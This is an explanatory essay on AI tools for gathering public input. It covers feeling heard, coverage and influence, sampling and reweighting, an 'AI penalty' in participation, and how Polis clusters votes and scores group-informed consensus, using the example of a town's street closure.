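# AI systems that gather public input, and what makes participants feel represented

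## What these systems do and what it means to be represented by them

A collective-input system is a process that uses software to gather many people's views, combine them and hand the result to a decision-maker, such as a city council, a ministry or a company. The views may be votes, written comments or recorded speech. Governments consulted the public long before they had such software, and AI came in largely because there was too much to read. In 2019 the French government's national consultation, the Grand Débat, collected 1.9 million submissions through an online platform, and analysts clustered them with an AI tool. The case appears in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 uses of AI from 22 countries. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.)

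Many of the newer tools use a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Such a program can also summarise, translate, classify and draft, which is most of what an official does with public comments. Aggregation uses a rule or model to combine many individual views into one collective output. Vote counts and language model summaries are both forms of aggregation, but a participant who doubts a summary cannot check it by recounting, as anyone with the ballots could check a vote.

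### Why organisers brought AI in

The theoretical case for AI starts from a trilemma in democratic theory. In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), the political scientist James Fishkin argued that people want political equality, participation and deliberation from democratic institutions, but that institutions which secure any two of these tend to lose the third. Political equality is the extent to which a process weighs each person's views equally. Participation is action by ordinary citizens meant to influence policy or the debate about it, and its demanding version is mass participation, in which most of the population takes part. Deliberation is the weighing of reasons about what should be done, in a shared and balanced discussion among people who have decent information and take part conscientiously.

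A referendum has mass participation and equality, but deliberation suffers because a voter whose ballot is one among millions has little reason to study the details. An open online forum can have plenty of people and plenty of argument, but participants select themselves, and organised groups can take it over. Fishkin's example is the Citizen's Briefing Book, an online consultation by Barack Obama's transition team. During two wars and an economic crisis, participants gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling.

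A citizens' assembly involves fewer people so that they can discuss a question at length. Organisers choose members by lot, give them evidence and access to experts, and have them deliberate before making recommendations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, put the typical size at 50 to 200 people, which excludes nearly everyone in a country of millions.

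Assemblies stay small partly because they take so much labour to run. The usual advice, repeated by the OECD, is to split participants into tables of six to eight, so a thousand participants would need well over a hundred facilitators, and somebody must then condense what every table produced. Enríquez and colleagues argue that language models can take over much of this work by prompting people to reflect, clustering thousands of contributions and keeping the exchange civil. Each extra participant would then require computing time but hardly any staff time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, likewise treat the technology as an attempt to answer the trilemma.

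The argument is good on organisers' costs but weaker on the time voters must spend. Using a model to process a million comments does not make a million people read one another's, and the weak incentive to inform oneself was a large part of the original problem. Fishkin is optimistic. He told The Creative Process, an interview series, that people in about 60 countries have used the AI-assisted platform he created with Stanford engineers, and that going further is a question of "collective political will". That is a wide spread, but it does not mean that most of any population has deliberated.

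Organisers often divide the work between a small group and a large one. The OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the Forum Against Fakes, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, ran in 2024 with the Federal Ministry of the Interior. An assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens discussed what to do about disinformation. An online platform collected proposals before the assembly met, took comments on its draft recommendations and put the final ones to a vote. Nearly 424,000 people took part online and in person. They cast more than 1.5 million votes but submitted only about 3,300 proposals and comments. Even if each of these came from a different person, fewer than one participant in a hundred wrote anything, so most people took part without deliberating.

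### One comment, from the question to the reply

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its high street to cars. Group A, 60 people, wants it closed. Group B is 25 shopkeepers who need deliveries, and group C is 15 disabled residents who need to reach the street by car. B and C are both minorities, in the sense that fewer people hold each group's view than hold the leading view. A minority in this sense need not be a demographic group, as the shopkeepers show. A woman in group C writes, "I can't walk from the car park. If cars go, I can't get to the pharmacy."

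Someone chose the question before she wrote her comment, and that choice limits what her comment can do. If the town asks for a yes or a no, her no is counted with that of a motorist who simply likes to drive through. If it asks how people should reach the high street, she can bring up the pharmacy. In 2023 Helsinki used an AI image simulator to involve residents and local businesses in repurposing three central streets that would stay closed to cars over the summer. How to repurpose the streets is a reasonable question, but it gives someone who objects to the closure no obvious way to say so. The OECD's 2022 participation guidelines tell organisers to define at the outset what impact citizens' contributions will have on the final decision, and to hold a process only when there is room for those contributions to matter.

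The amount of room depends on the kind of process. The OECD distinguishes information, where the government tells people things, from consultation, where people respond to an issue the government has already defined. In what it calls engagement, citizens also help to set the agenda and propose options, although the authorities often still make the final decision. The high-street exercise is a consultation, so the woman should not expect the larger role that engagement would give her.

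Next the town recruits participants. It can issue an open call, invite particular people or hold a civic lottery, which draws names at random. An open call might bring in every shopkeeper on the traders' association's mailing list but very few people who find it hard to leave the house. The town then collects people's views. A form with an agree–disagree scale would record her opposition but not the reason for it, whereas a free-text box or a spoken interview can record both.

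The system then aggregates the responses. A simple vote would favour closing the street and leave no record of the pharmacy. Other tools keep more detail. Polis groups people by how they vote on short statements, and the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts a text that a whole group might endorse. A language model can also summarise all the comments, but a summary can obscure or omit some people's concerns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. The tool folds those 200 into a general "community impact" category or drops them. In the town, a summary could similarly mention "accessibility concerns", which would be accurate but could make a councillor think of kerb heights instead of the pharmacy.

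Some systems let participants correct the result. In 2024 the city of Cambridge in England surveyed residents about design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, drafted five principles from the answers and asked residents to comment on the draft. An AI tool helped analyse the replies, and the council's consultation team estimated that it halved the time needed for the written ones. Weinberg asks organisers to show each participant how the system categorised their input and let them flag a misreading. The woman could then replace "accessibility" with "needs to arrive by car", a difference that neither she nor the council would be likely to notice otherwise.

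The council then decides whether to close the street, leave it open, or close it with exceptions for delivery hours and disabled drivers. Afterwards, it may or may not report back to participants. Under the OECD's guidelines, an authority should tell participants the outcome and give a clear justification whenever it does not use their input. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021. AI has least to offer at this stage. Software can trace a comment to a clause in the council's plan, but only the council can decide what the plan includes, and the OECD concludes that no digital tool can repair the disconnection between participation and decisions.

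### Feeling heard, coverage and influence

Whether the process represented the woman depends on what "represented" means. There are three facts to establish, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Feeling heard is a participant's own report that others listened to their view and took it seriously, so nobody else can supply it. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) identified five components: having a voice, receiving attention, receiving empathy, receiving respect, and sharing some common ground with the listener. They condensed these into an eight-item questionnaire, using surveys of 194 people in the Netherlands and 1,000 in the United States. They studied everyday conversation, however, and expected that feeling heard by a government might be different. On a platform, it is also not obvious whether the listener is the model, the council or the other residents.

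Coverage is the degree to which a participant's view appears in the system's output, such as a summary or group statement. An outsider can check it by comparing the output with the participant's comment. The phrase "accessibility concerns" covers the woman's view only slightly.

Influence is the difference that a participant's or group's input made to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the council had always meant to exempt disabled drivers, her comment had no influence on the exemption, however closely the two match. In a real dispute in York, in the north of England, the council in 2021 made permanent a ban on parking in pedestrianised central streets by holders of blue badges, the British parking permits for disabled people, which outraged disability activists.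 Councillors overturned the ban after Labour took control in May 2023, as the BBC's *York city centre blue badge parking ban overturned* reports, and the new leader had called the reversal a "top priority". The activists got the outcome they wanted, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much of it they caused and how much came from a change of party that might have happened anyway.

Each of the three can occur alone. Feeling heard would occur alone if an interviewer listened to the woman with evident care and then lost the recording. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 181 people, in which an interactive display of participants' predicted views and recorded experiences raised trust and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Coverage would occur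 alone if town officials reprinted the pharmacy comment in full but closed the street to everyone without explanation. Influence would occur alone if the summary omitted the comment, but an engineer who happened to read the original moved the planned bollards so that cars could still stop at the pharmacy and told nobody, leaving the woman to believe that no one had read what she wrote.

The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate comes close to that last case on a national scale, though it did not use AI. President Emmanuel Macron promised its 150 randomly selected members that their proposals would go "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum. According to the German broadcaster DW, the climate bill that followed contained fewer than half of the proposals, and one member complained that the government "just picked what they wanted". At their last meeting, the members rated the government's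 response 3.7 out of 10 overall and 2.5 on whether it would reach the emissions target, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. But a later briefing, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations and concluded that the impact was more significant than people generally assumed.

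The scores measure disappointment with the response, which is similar to not feeling heard but not the same. And if ministers selected the proposals that fitted existing policy, a possibility the briefing set out to examine, then 20 percent overstates the convention's influence. Still, the promise probably contributed to the disappointment, because members who had expected every proposal to go forward unfiltered could see partial adoption as a refusal to listen.

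Workplace research suggests the same. In *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, speakers reported that a listener's attention mattered but was typically not enough. They felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs, and unheard when nothing followed. This is in tension with the view in research on voice, summarised by Roos and colleagues, that people can experience voice without influencing the decision.

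The three do sometimes occur together. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States spent 20 years revising its rules for allocating donor kidneys after patients and others objected that the old ones were unfair. Everyone affected could contribute, and several rounds of feedback followed. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables.

Some people in the town will not get the decision they want. Procedural justice is how fair people think the decision-making process was, regardless of whether they like the decision. Losers' consent is the acceptance of a decision as legitimate by people who wanted a different one. The two are linked because, according to Fulay and colleagues, acceptance depends less on outcomes alone than on whether the procedure seems fair and the deliberation good. The OECD's surveys are consistent with this but don't prove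 it. Among people who feel they have a say in what government does, 69 percent report high trust in it, compared with 22 percent of those who do not. But trusting a government may itself lead people to believe they have a say.

Consent also does not show that a decision was acceptable. Fishkin has another principle, non-tyranny, which rules out a policy that imposes severe deprivations on some people when an alternative would have imposed them on nobody. If a full closure cuts group C off from the pharmacy, and the council could have exempted disabled drivers without serious harm to anyone, the full closure fails that test, even if all fifteen people in the group feel that the town heard them out.

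## Who takes part and how their views are collected

Before an AI system collects any public input, the organiser decides what to ask, whom to invite and how people may answer. Any of these decisions can exclude someone whose needs are at stake, and that person may never find out.

### Who sets the question

The organiser usually sets the question, and how much participants can change it varies. The OECD describes the Deschutes Civic Assembly in Oregon, whose organisers asked delegates in late 2024 what the priorities should be for preventing and ending youth homelessness. The delegates made 23 recommendations, on topics from governance to funding, but the question did not cover homelessness among older people.

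Finland's innovation lab Sitra gave participants more room to raise their own concerns in its 2024 consultation "What do you think, Finland?". Over 18,000 people voted on "seed" statements, which organisers supply to start a discussion, and participants could also submit their own. This helps someone whose concern the organisers overlooked, though a statement submitted on the last day will reach fewer voters than one that was there from the start. In Chile, the Senate brought 514 people together online for three days in 2021 to discuss pensions and healthcare, which an earlier national consultation had selected as priorities.

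Officials can also look for topics in what people already say. In 2019 UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, used AI to transcribe and analyse radio conversations in Uganda about public policy and government action. This may reveal concerns that nobody in government thought to ask about. But if officials pick topics by how often they come up, they favour whoever talks most. Fifteen disabled residents are unlikely to mention access to a pharmacy often enough for officials to pick it.

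### Who is invited and who answers

An open invitation is cheap and can bring in thousands of people, but it favours those with time, a strong opinion or, like the town's shopkeepers, an organisation behind them. One campaigner with a language model can also easily flood an open process with comments that look like the work of hundreds of people, a practice called astroturfing. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that this can skew the outcome.

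A survey company can instead use a standing panel of people who have agreed to answer questions, and fill quotas so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender and region. Within each quota the respondents are still volunteers, and on an online panel they all have internet access. Panels can also differ greatly from the public. For the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey series, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,103 people in 69 countries through Prolific, an online service that supplies study participants. Sixty-seven percent were under 35, and the sample also leaned towards urban and digitally engaged people. The organisation acknowledges this and does not present the result as a nationally representative poll.

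Selecting participants by lot reduces the advantage of people who seek out consultations. Over 1,000 assemblies and similar bodies worldwide have used this method, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* It does not remove self-selection, because people can ignore the invitation. The Deschutes organisers wrote to 12,500 residents to fill 30 seats. They judged the panel culturally and demographically representative of the county, but a panel can match a county on every characteristic they checked and still consist of the sort of people who answer such letters.

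Small panels can also miss a group by chance. If a group makes up 3 percent of the population, a random panel of 30 will include none of its members about 40 percent of the time, since 0.97 to the power of 30 is 0.40. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for groups they think of. They will probably think of age and gender, but are much less likely to consider people who can reach a pharmacy only by car.

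When a sample doesn't match the population, the usual remedy is to reweight it. Each respondent gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so that each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 50 of the town's 100 residents answer an open call, of whom 30 are from group A, 18 are shopkeepers and 2 are disabled residents. Disabled residents are 15 percent of the town but 4 percent of the sample, so each of the two gets a weight of 0.15/0.04, or 3.75. Each shopkeeper gets 0.25/0.36, or about 0.69, and each member of group A gets 1.

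The weighted result also rests heavily on two people. By a standard approximation, the responses are only as informative as about 37 equally weighted ones (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 2,500/66.8). So the town has lost roughly a quarter of its sample's precision. Bias is a more serious problem. If the two who answered are the members of group C who get about most easily, weighting multiplies an untypical view by 3.75. If nobody from group C had answered, the formula would divide by zero. Weights also have a clear meaning for votes but hardly any for comments. If neither of the two mentioned the pharmacy, weighting can't add it to the record.

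### Votes, text and conversation

The form of input limits what participants can say. Voting on ready-made statements is quick, and the organiser can compare thousands of answers because everyone responds to the same words. But participants can express a need only if somebody has written a statement close to it. For example, a woman who wants disabled drivers to keep access to the high street can disagree with "The high street should be closed to cars", but can't explain why. If the list also includes "Disabled drivers should keep access", she can express her view without writing, which helps people who find writing hard.

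Free text lets participants raise problems they weren't asked about, provided that they are confident enough to write and that someone reads their answers properly. AI drafting tools can help with the writing, and the OECD sees them as a way to reduce self-censorship, though it also warns that they may make contributions less original. The risk is greatest for someone with an unusual point. If a tool turns "I can't get to the pharmacy" into a paragraph about inclusive mobility, it removes the specific problem the person was reporting.

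An AI interviewer is a language model that asks questions, by text or voice, and follows up on the answers. It could ask the woman why the car park is no use to her, and learn about a distance or a steep slope that she would not have thought to mention. A human interviewer can do this too, but rarely for thousands of people. Follow-up questions can also steer people's answers. If the interviewer keeps returning to air quality, people will talk more about air quality than they otherwise would. Some systems also use the interview to brief an agent representative, an AI agent that takes part in a discussion on the person's behalf.

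Unlike a form, a conversation also gives the participant a reply, so it matters whether a machine's reply can make anyone feel heard.

### Feeling heard by a machine

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separately varied who wrote a reply and who the recipient believed had written it. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told each recipient that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it, which produced four combinations. According to *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that re-ran the analysis on the study's data, 456 people rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

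People felt more heard when AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as AI. In the re-run, authorship explained about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings and the label about 6 percent. On the seven-point scale, AI authorship raised ratings by roughly 0.6 of a point and the AI label lowered them by roughly 0.7. There was no sign that the label affected AI-written and human-written replies differently. Correctly labelled AI and human replies therefore made people feel about equally heard, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also notes.

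Two features of the experiment limit what an organiser can learn from it. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* points out that the people writing the replies had no training, so the AI had weak competition. The participants were also describing personal troubles to someone who had no power over them. Yin and colleagues found that AI did well partly because it offered emotional support and held back on practical suggestions, which may suit a person in distress. But the woman in the town wants an exemption for disabled drivers, and a sympathetic reply could make her feel heard for a while without making the exemption more likely.

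Later experiments have mostly confirmed the label effect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them, according to a summary from the Hebrew University. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the AI was labelled as human.

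In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice as less empathic by 0.27 of a standard deviation when its label named AI as the author, and by 0.26 when the label named a human working with AI. If a council labels a text "drafted by AI, checked by our staff", mentioning the staff may not offset the effect of mentioning AI.

Leaving the label off the reply, or putting an official's name on it, could avoid the loss, but the participant would then feel heard by a person who had not listened. A participant who found out would have good reason to distrust the whole process.

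Other evidence suggests that honest labels do less damage than these results imply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, and always told them the truth about the source. In one of the four studies, with 196 students, AI replies scored 0.84 points higher on feeling heard. In another, which used human replies selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders, the gap was only 0.21 points. Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing it with mediocre human writing, which a busy consultation team might also produce. However, participants were not randomly assigned to human or AI replies. They rated only the replies they chose, and may have chosen AI when they expected it to do well.

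A person with an unpopular view might welcome not having a human listener. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed adults in the United States on support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People feared negative judgment less when the support came from AI, and they found the AI more empathic than they had expected. A resident who opposes a popular street closure may likewise speak more freely to a machine than to a neighbour collecting opinions. That advantage could disappear if she remembers that officials will read what she says.

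Wenger and colleagues' participants rated the AI replies higher than the human ones but chose the human source more often, in 57 to 62 percent of trials across the first three studies. This is the most awkward result for organisers because consultations are voluntary, and people who decline an AI interviewer contribute nothing, even if they would have liked it.

### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, measured this reluctance for public deliberation and called it the AI penalty. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three descriptions, chosen at random, gave the task to AI tools, and the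 other three gave it to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected the deliberation to be. The quality questions covered trust, fairness and whether people like the respondent would find it hard to get their voices heard.

Willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale when AI did the task, and the share of respondents above the midpoint fell from 47.4 to 40.0 percent. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower, and the share above the midpoint fell from 56.9 to 47.5 percent. The drop in willingness is small compared with the spread of individual answers, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, but an organiser would still notice losing roughly one in six of the people who were willing.

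Respondents were especially wary of using AI for tasks such as summarising content, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, which are the tasks organisers most want to give it. They rated AI about the same as humans at fact-checking. They may have been warier of AI summarising than fact-checking, even if they thought it was better at summarising, because people mind most when a machine handles what they have said. The survey did not test this explanation.

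The penalty depended on what people thought of AI in particular. Their views of technology in general made no difference. For each point by which a respondent rated AI's risks above the average, the penalty grew by 0.13. Someone two points above the average would therefore have a penalty of about 0.56, and someone a little more than two points below it would have almost none. Seeing more benefits in AI reduced the penalty, as did a tendency to attribute human qualities such as humour or morals to it. Experience of using AI reduced it only slightly, by 0.03 per point, so organisers should not count on familiarity alone. Among the 761 people who at least once had no interest in an AI-run session, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans. (The researchers had a language model sort these answers.)

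Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the result as a new deliberative divide that does not follow the familiar divides of education and social background. This makes it hard to correct, because weights and reserved seats only work on characteristics the organiser has recorded. An assembly could match the population perfectly on age, gender, region and education even if nearly everyone who fears AI had stayed at home. If the question is about AI itself, the missing people are the ones most likely to disagree with those present. An organiser could ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and correct for it, but would need to know how common each attitude is in the whole population, including among people who do not answer surveys.

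The size of the penalty in a real consultation is less certain, because nobody in the survey had to accept or decline an actual invitation. Each respondent also saw AI and human versions one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast, whereas a real invitation describes only one process. Human moderators are also not always available. In a town with a small budget, the alternative to an AI summary may be comments that nobody reads, and the survey did not cover that case.

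The Collective Intelligence Project found the public more favourable to AI. Asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, 49.7 percent of respondents chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. For local services, 46.7 percent wanted help from AI and 35.8 percent from humans. The respondents were mostly young people on an online platform, so the sample probably under-represents people who are put off by AI. The questions also differed, since helping respondents understand an issue does not change their own words. It may matter more that 48.7 percent said a main reason they have no say in community decisions is that their view will not change anything. Replacing the AI with human moderators would not address that objection.

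DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, warns that introducing AI where people distrust it could damage trust in the whole deliberative process. It regards some uses, such as transcription, translation and captioning, as having almost no downside for participants' own deliberation. These uses bring in people who could not otherwise take part.

### Language, disability and digital access

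The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), prepared with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the widest survey of such uses and the full review behind the 50 cases. It sorts AI tools into nine types. Translation, virtual assistants and tools for analysing comments are among the most common. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe used automatic translation so that people could contribute in any of the 24 official languages, and New York City offers machine translation on its participation platform.

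Other tools address disability or a lack of digital skills. Brazil's federal platform has an animated figure that translates its content into sign language. In England, Swindon's council built a tool that turns technical documents into Easy Read, a simplified format for people with learning disabilities. In 2019, the Swiss city of Lugano collected and transcribed spoken contributions to a consultation on self-driving vehicles, about 2,500 statements. Bogotá runs its participation chatbot on WhatsApp, which many residents already have on their phones. A telephone line that transcribes what she says might help the woman in the town more than a better summary would.

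The cases show that governments use such tools, but they are weaker evidence that the tools bring in people who would otherwise stay away. The OECD describes what the access tools do but does not report how many people joined because of them. It found the cases through desk research and says that its findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation. Of the 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, so a resident who learned to use a tool might not find it at the next consultation.

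The same technology can also exclude people. Language models work better in languages with plenty of training text, such as English, Spanish and Mandarin, and the OECD warns that contributions in other languages may not get equal treatment. A speaker of a minority language could submit a comment without difficulty and have the system misread it, which is harder to notice than a missing translation button. Sitra's partners in Finland had to tune Polis to work adequately in Finnish, the country's main language. A consultation that runs only online excludes many older people and people in remote areas with poor connections. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) lists new forms of digital exclusion among the risks.

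### People who never entered

If people don't take part, no later stage can make up for their absence. Suppose participants in two towns submit exactly the same votes and comments. In one town, the residents who stayed away agree with the majority, while in the other they cannot reach the pharmacy without a car. Any method that works only from the submissions must give both towns the same result, whether it counts votes or uses the best language model available, so the result cannot depend on what the absent residents think.

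The views of people who don't take part may still get into the output by luck. For example, a daughter might write in about her father's trips to the pharmacy, and the summary would then cover his need. But nothing in the process ensures this. Because the father submitted nothing himself, no one can check the summary against his submission, and he gave no input that could have influenced it.

An organiser can bring in outside information, such as census figures, an old survey or a model's simulation of the missing residents. The OECD says simulated citizens could be useful in very specific contexts, such as standing for future generations, whom nobody can consult. But it says governments should not treat them as a substitute for involving citizens. DemocracyNext objects that a synthetic population does not learn or listen to anyone. A simulation can also be wrong. For group C, it might mention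 ramps and kerbs, as a lot of writing about disability does, but leave out the pharmacy, and the woman could correct it only if somebody asked her.

If the council has 50 replies and only two are from disabled residents, it can telephone or visit some of the other thirteen while the consultation is still open.

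## Grouping people by their votes on short statements

Suppose that all 100 residents eventually take part, and the town uses Polis to combine their views. Polis is open-source software, first developed in 2012, that sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote on one another's statements. It analyses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so it needs no language model. Organisers have used it in places as different as Taiwan and Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nobody keeps a full list of these consultations, but Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found usable data from 271 and analysed 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period.

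### From votes to opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organiser writes a prompt and some seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's.

The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. Much of the table is empty because people leave before voting on everything. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times. If the woman in group C never saw a statement about loading bays, Polis treats her as holding the average opinion of it.

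Polis then uses principal component analysis to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map. The technique finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining difference. Each participant becomes a point on the map, with people who voted alike close together. Filling gaps with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre, so Polis moves them back out by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For example, someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out.

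The map can leave out most of the variation in votes. In a 2015 consultation about Uber on the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan, the first direction captured 22 percent of the variation and the second 6 percent. Some of the remaining 72 percent was presumably noise, but a small group that differs from everyone else on only two or three statements could easily disappear at this step.

Polis finds groups on the map using k-means clustering. The program places a number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its people and reassigns everyone, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. A new number must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, which stops the display from changing with every vote.

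Finally, Polis picks out statements typical of each group. It divides the estimated share of the group that voted a certain way by the share of everyone else who did, and gives more weight to differences that are unlikely to be due to chance. It uses statements the group disagreed with only if it finds none that the group agreed with, which can hide what the group cares about most. Suppose 14 of the 15 disabled residents in Group C support a plan that exempts disabled drivers, as do 48 of the other 85 residents. A plan without the exemption is rejected by 14 of the 15, but by only 13 of the others. Polis would describe Group C by its support for the first plan, even though the group is about 1.6 times as likely as everyone else to agree with that plan and 5.5 times as likely to disagree with the second.

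### Which statements people see

Polis draws each person's next statement at random, but some statements have much better odds than others. The chance of being next is proportional to a priority score:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has so far, a is (agrees + 1)/(S + 2), p is (passes + 1)/(S + 2), and E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor is a bonus for new statements that starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and to 3 after ten.

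The formula favours statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements have five votes each and the same E, and all five voters agreed with the first. The first is 36 times as likely as the second to come up next if all five disagreed with the second, and 1,296 times as likely if all five passed on it. Gelauff warns that a few early passes can keep a statement from being shown for a long time. This is a risk for group C, because "pass" is the natural answer from someone who walks to the high street and has never thought about how others reach the pharmacy.

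Polis gave every statement an equal chance until January 2018, and a bug brought equal chances back from March 2025 to July 2026. Consultations run while the bug was present did not follow the procedure in the 2021 paper, and may have given unpopular statements a better chance.

Moderators also affect which statements participants see. Under strict moderation, a statement appears only after the moderator approves it, while under the permissive setting it appears at once and the moderator can remove it later. About half of the conversations with a known setting used strict moderation. Moderators rejected roughly 45 percent of the 37,000 or so statements that participants submitted, and fewer than half of the statements reached any other participant. A few very large conversations account for much of this, and in the typical conversation nearly 90 percent of submissions reached another participant.

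In the Uber consultation, according to Small and colleagues, moderators removed statements that were unclear or irrelevant, or that repeated a sentiment already present. These rules are sensible, but a hurried moderator could take "I can't get to the pharmacy" for a repeat of "Keep the street accessible". The woman who wrote it would not find out, because Polis does not tell participants whether the moderator accepted their statements. This is a strange omission in a tool for listening to people, and it would be easy to fix.

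Late statements are also at a disadvantage because the bonus for new statements helps only with people who are still taking part. In Gelauff's data, the median first session lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5 percent of participants came back for another. The true return rate may be higher, because Polis can count a returning participant as a new one. Still, most people who voted before a statement appeared will never see it.

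### Group-informed consensus

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement a score that its developers call group-informed consensus (or group-aware consensus, in the 2021 paper). It computes (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2) for each cluster and multiplies the results. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score, but people who never saw the statement are not counted. The added 1 and 2 give a cluster with no votes a neutral value of one half and keep one or two early votes from producing an extreme result.

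Suppose the residents vote on a full closure and two compromises. Statement 2 would close the street but exempt deliveries and disabled drivers. Statement 3 would exempt only deliveries. Everyone votes, and nobody passes.

| | A agrees (of 60) | B agrees (of 25) | C agrees (of 15) | Plain count | Score, three clusters | Score, B and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 2 | 33 | 15 | 14 | 62 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
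| Statement 3 | 48 | 24 | 1 | 73 | 0.086 | 0.489 |

Statement 3 wins a plain count by 73 votes to 62. With three clusters, statement 2 scores 34/62 × 16/27 × 15/17, or 0.287, and statement 3 scores 49/62 × 25/27 × 2/17, or 0.086. Statement 3 does better in the first two clusters, but the 2/17 from group C brings its score below statement 2's. The developers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring highly, even if every other group supports it unanimously.

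But if the software puts B and C in one cluster, statement 3 wins again, by 0.489 to 0.392. The cluster has 40 members, and the 24 shopkeepers who like statement 3 outnumber the 14 disabled residents who do not. This merger is quite likely because B and C both object to a full closure, which puts them on the same side of the town's main divide, and Polis usually reports only two groups. It did so in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure.

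So whether group C can block anything depends largely on the number of clusters, which residents don't vote on. With two clusters, C keeps its power only if the software puts it in a cluster of its own. A and B then form the other cluster, and statement 2 wins by 0.497 to 0.099.

A separate cluster protects a group only while its members are fairly united. If six of the fifteen disabled residents agreed with statement 3, it would win by 0.301 to 0.287 even with three clusters, although most of the group still opposed it.

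In a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of public conversations, a speaker recalls the designer of Polis explaining that a group of five people stays visible on screen beside a group of tens of thousands. This helps other participants notice a minority if the clustering has found it. The speaker also describes a stricter test for consensus between two groups, in which a statement needs support equal to the whole larger group plus half of the smaller one. In a 60–40 split that is 80 percent, and neither of the town's statements would pass.

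### Other bridging rules

Group-informed consensus is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) classes Polis as a bridging platform, along with Remesh, a commercial platform where participants write answers and rate other people's. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares the two platforms' ranking rules. On Remesh, the organiser typically fixes the groups in advance, for example as Israelis and Palestinians, and a statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least.

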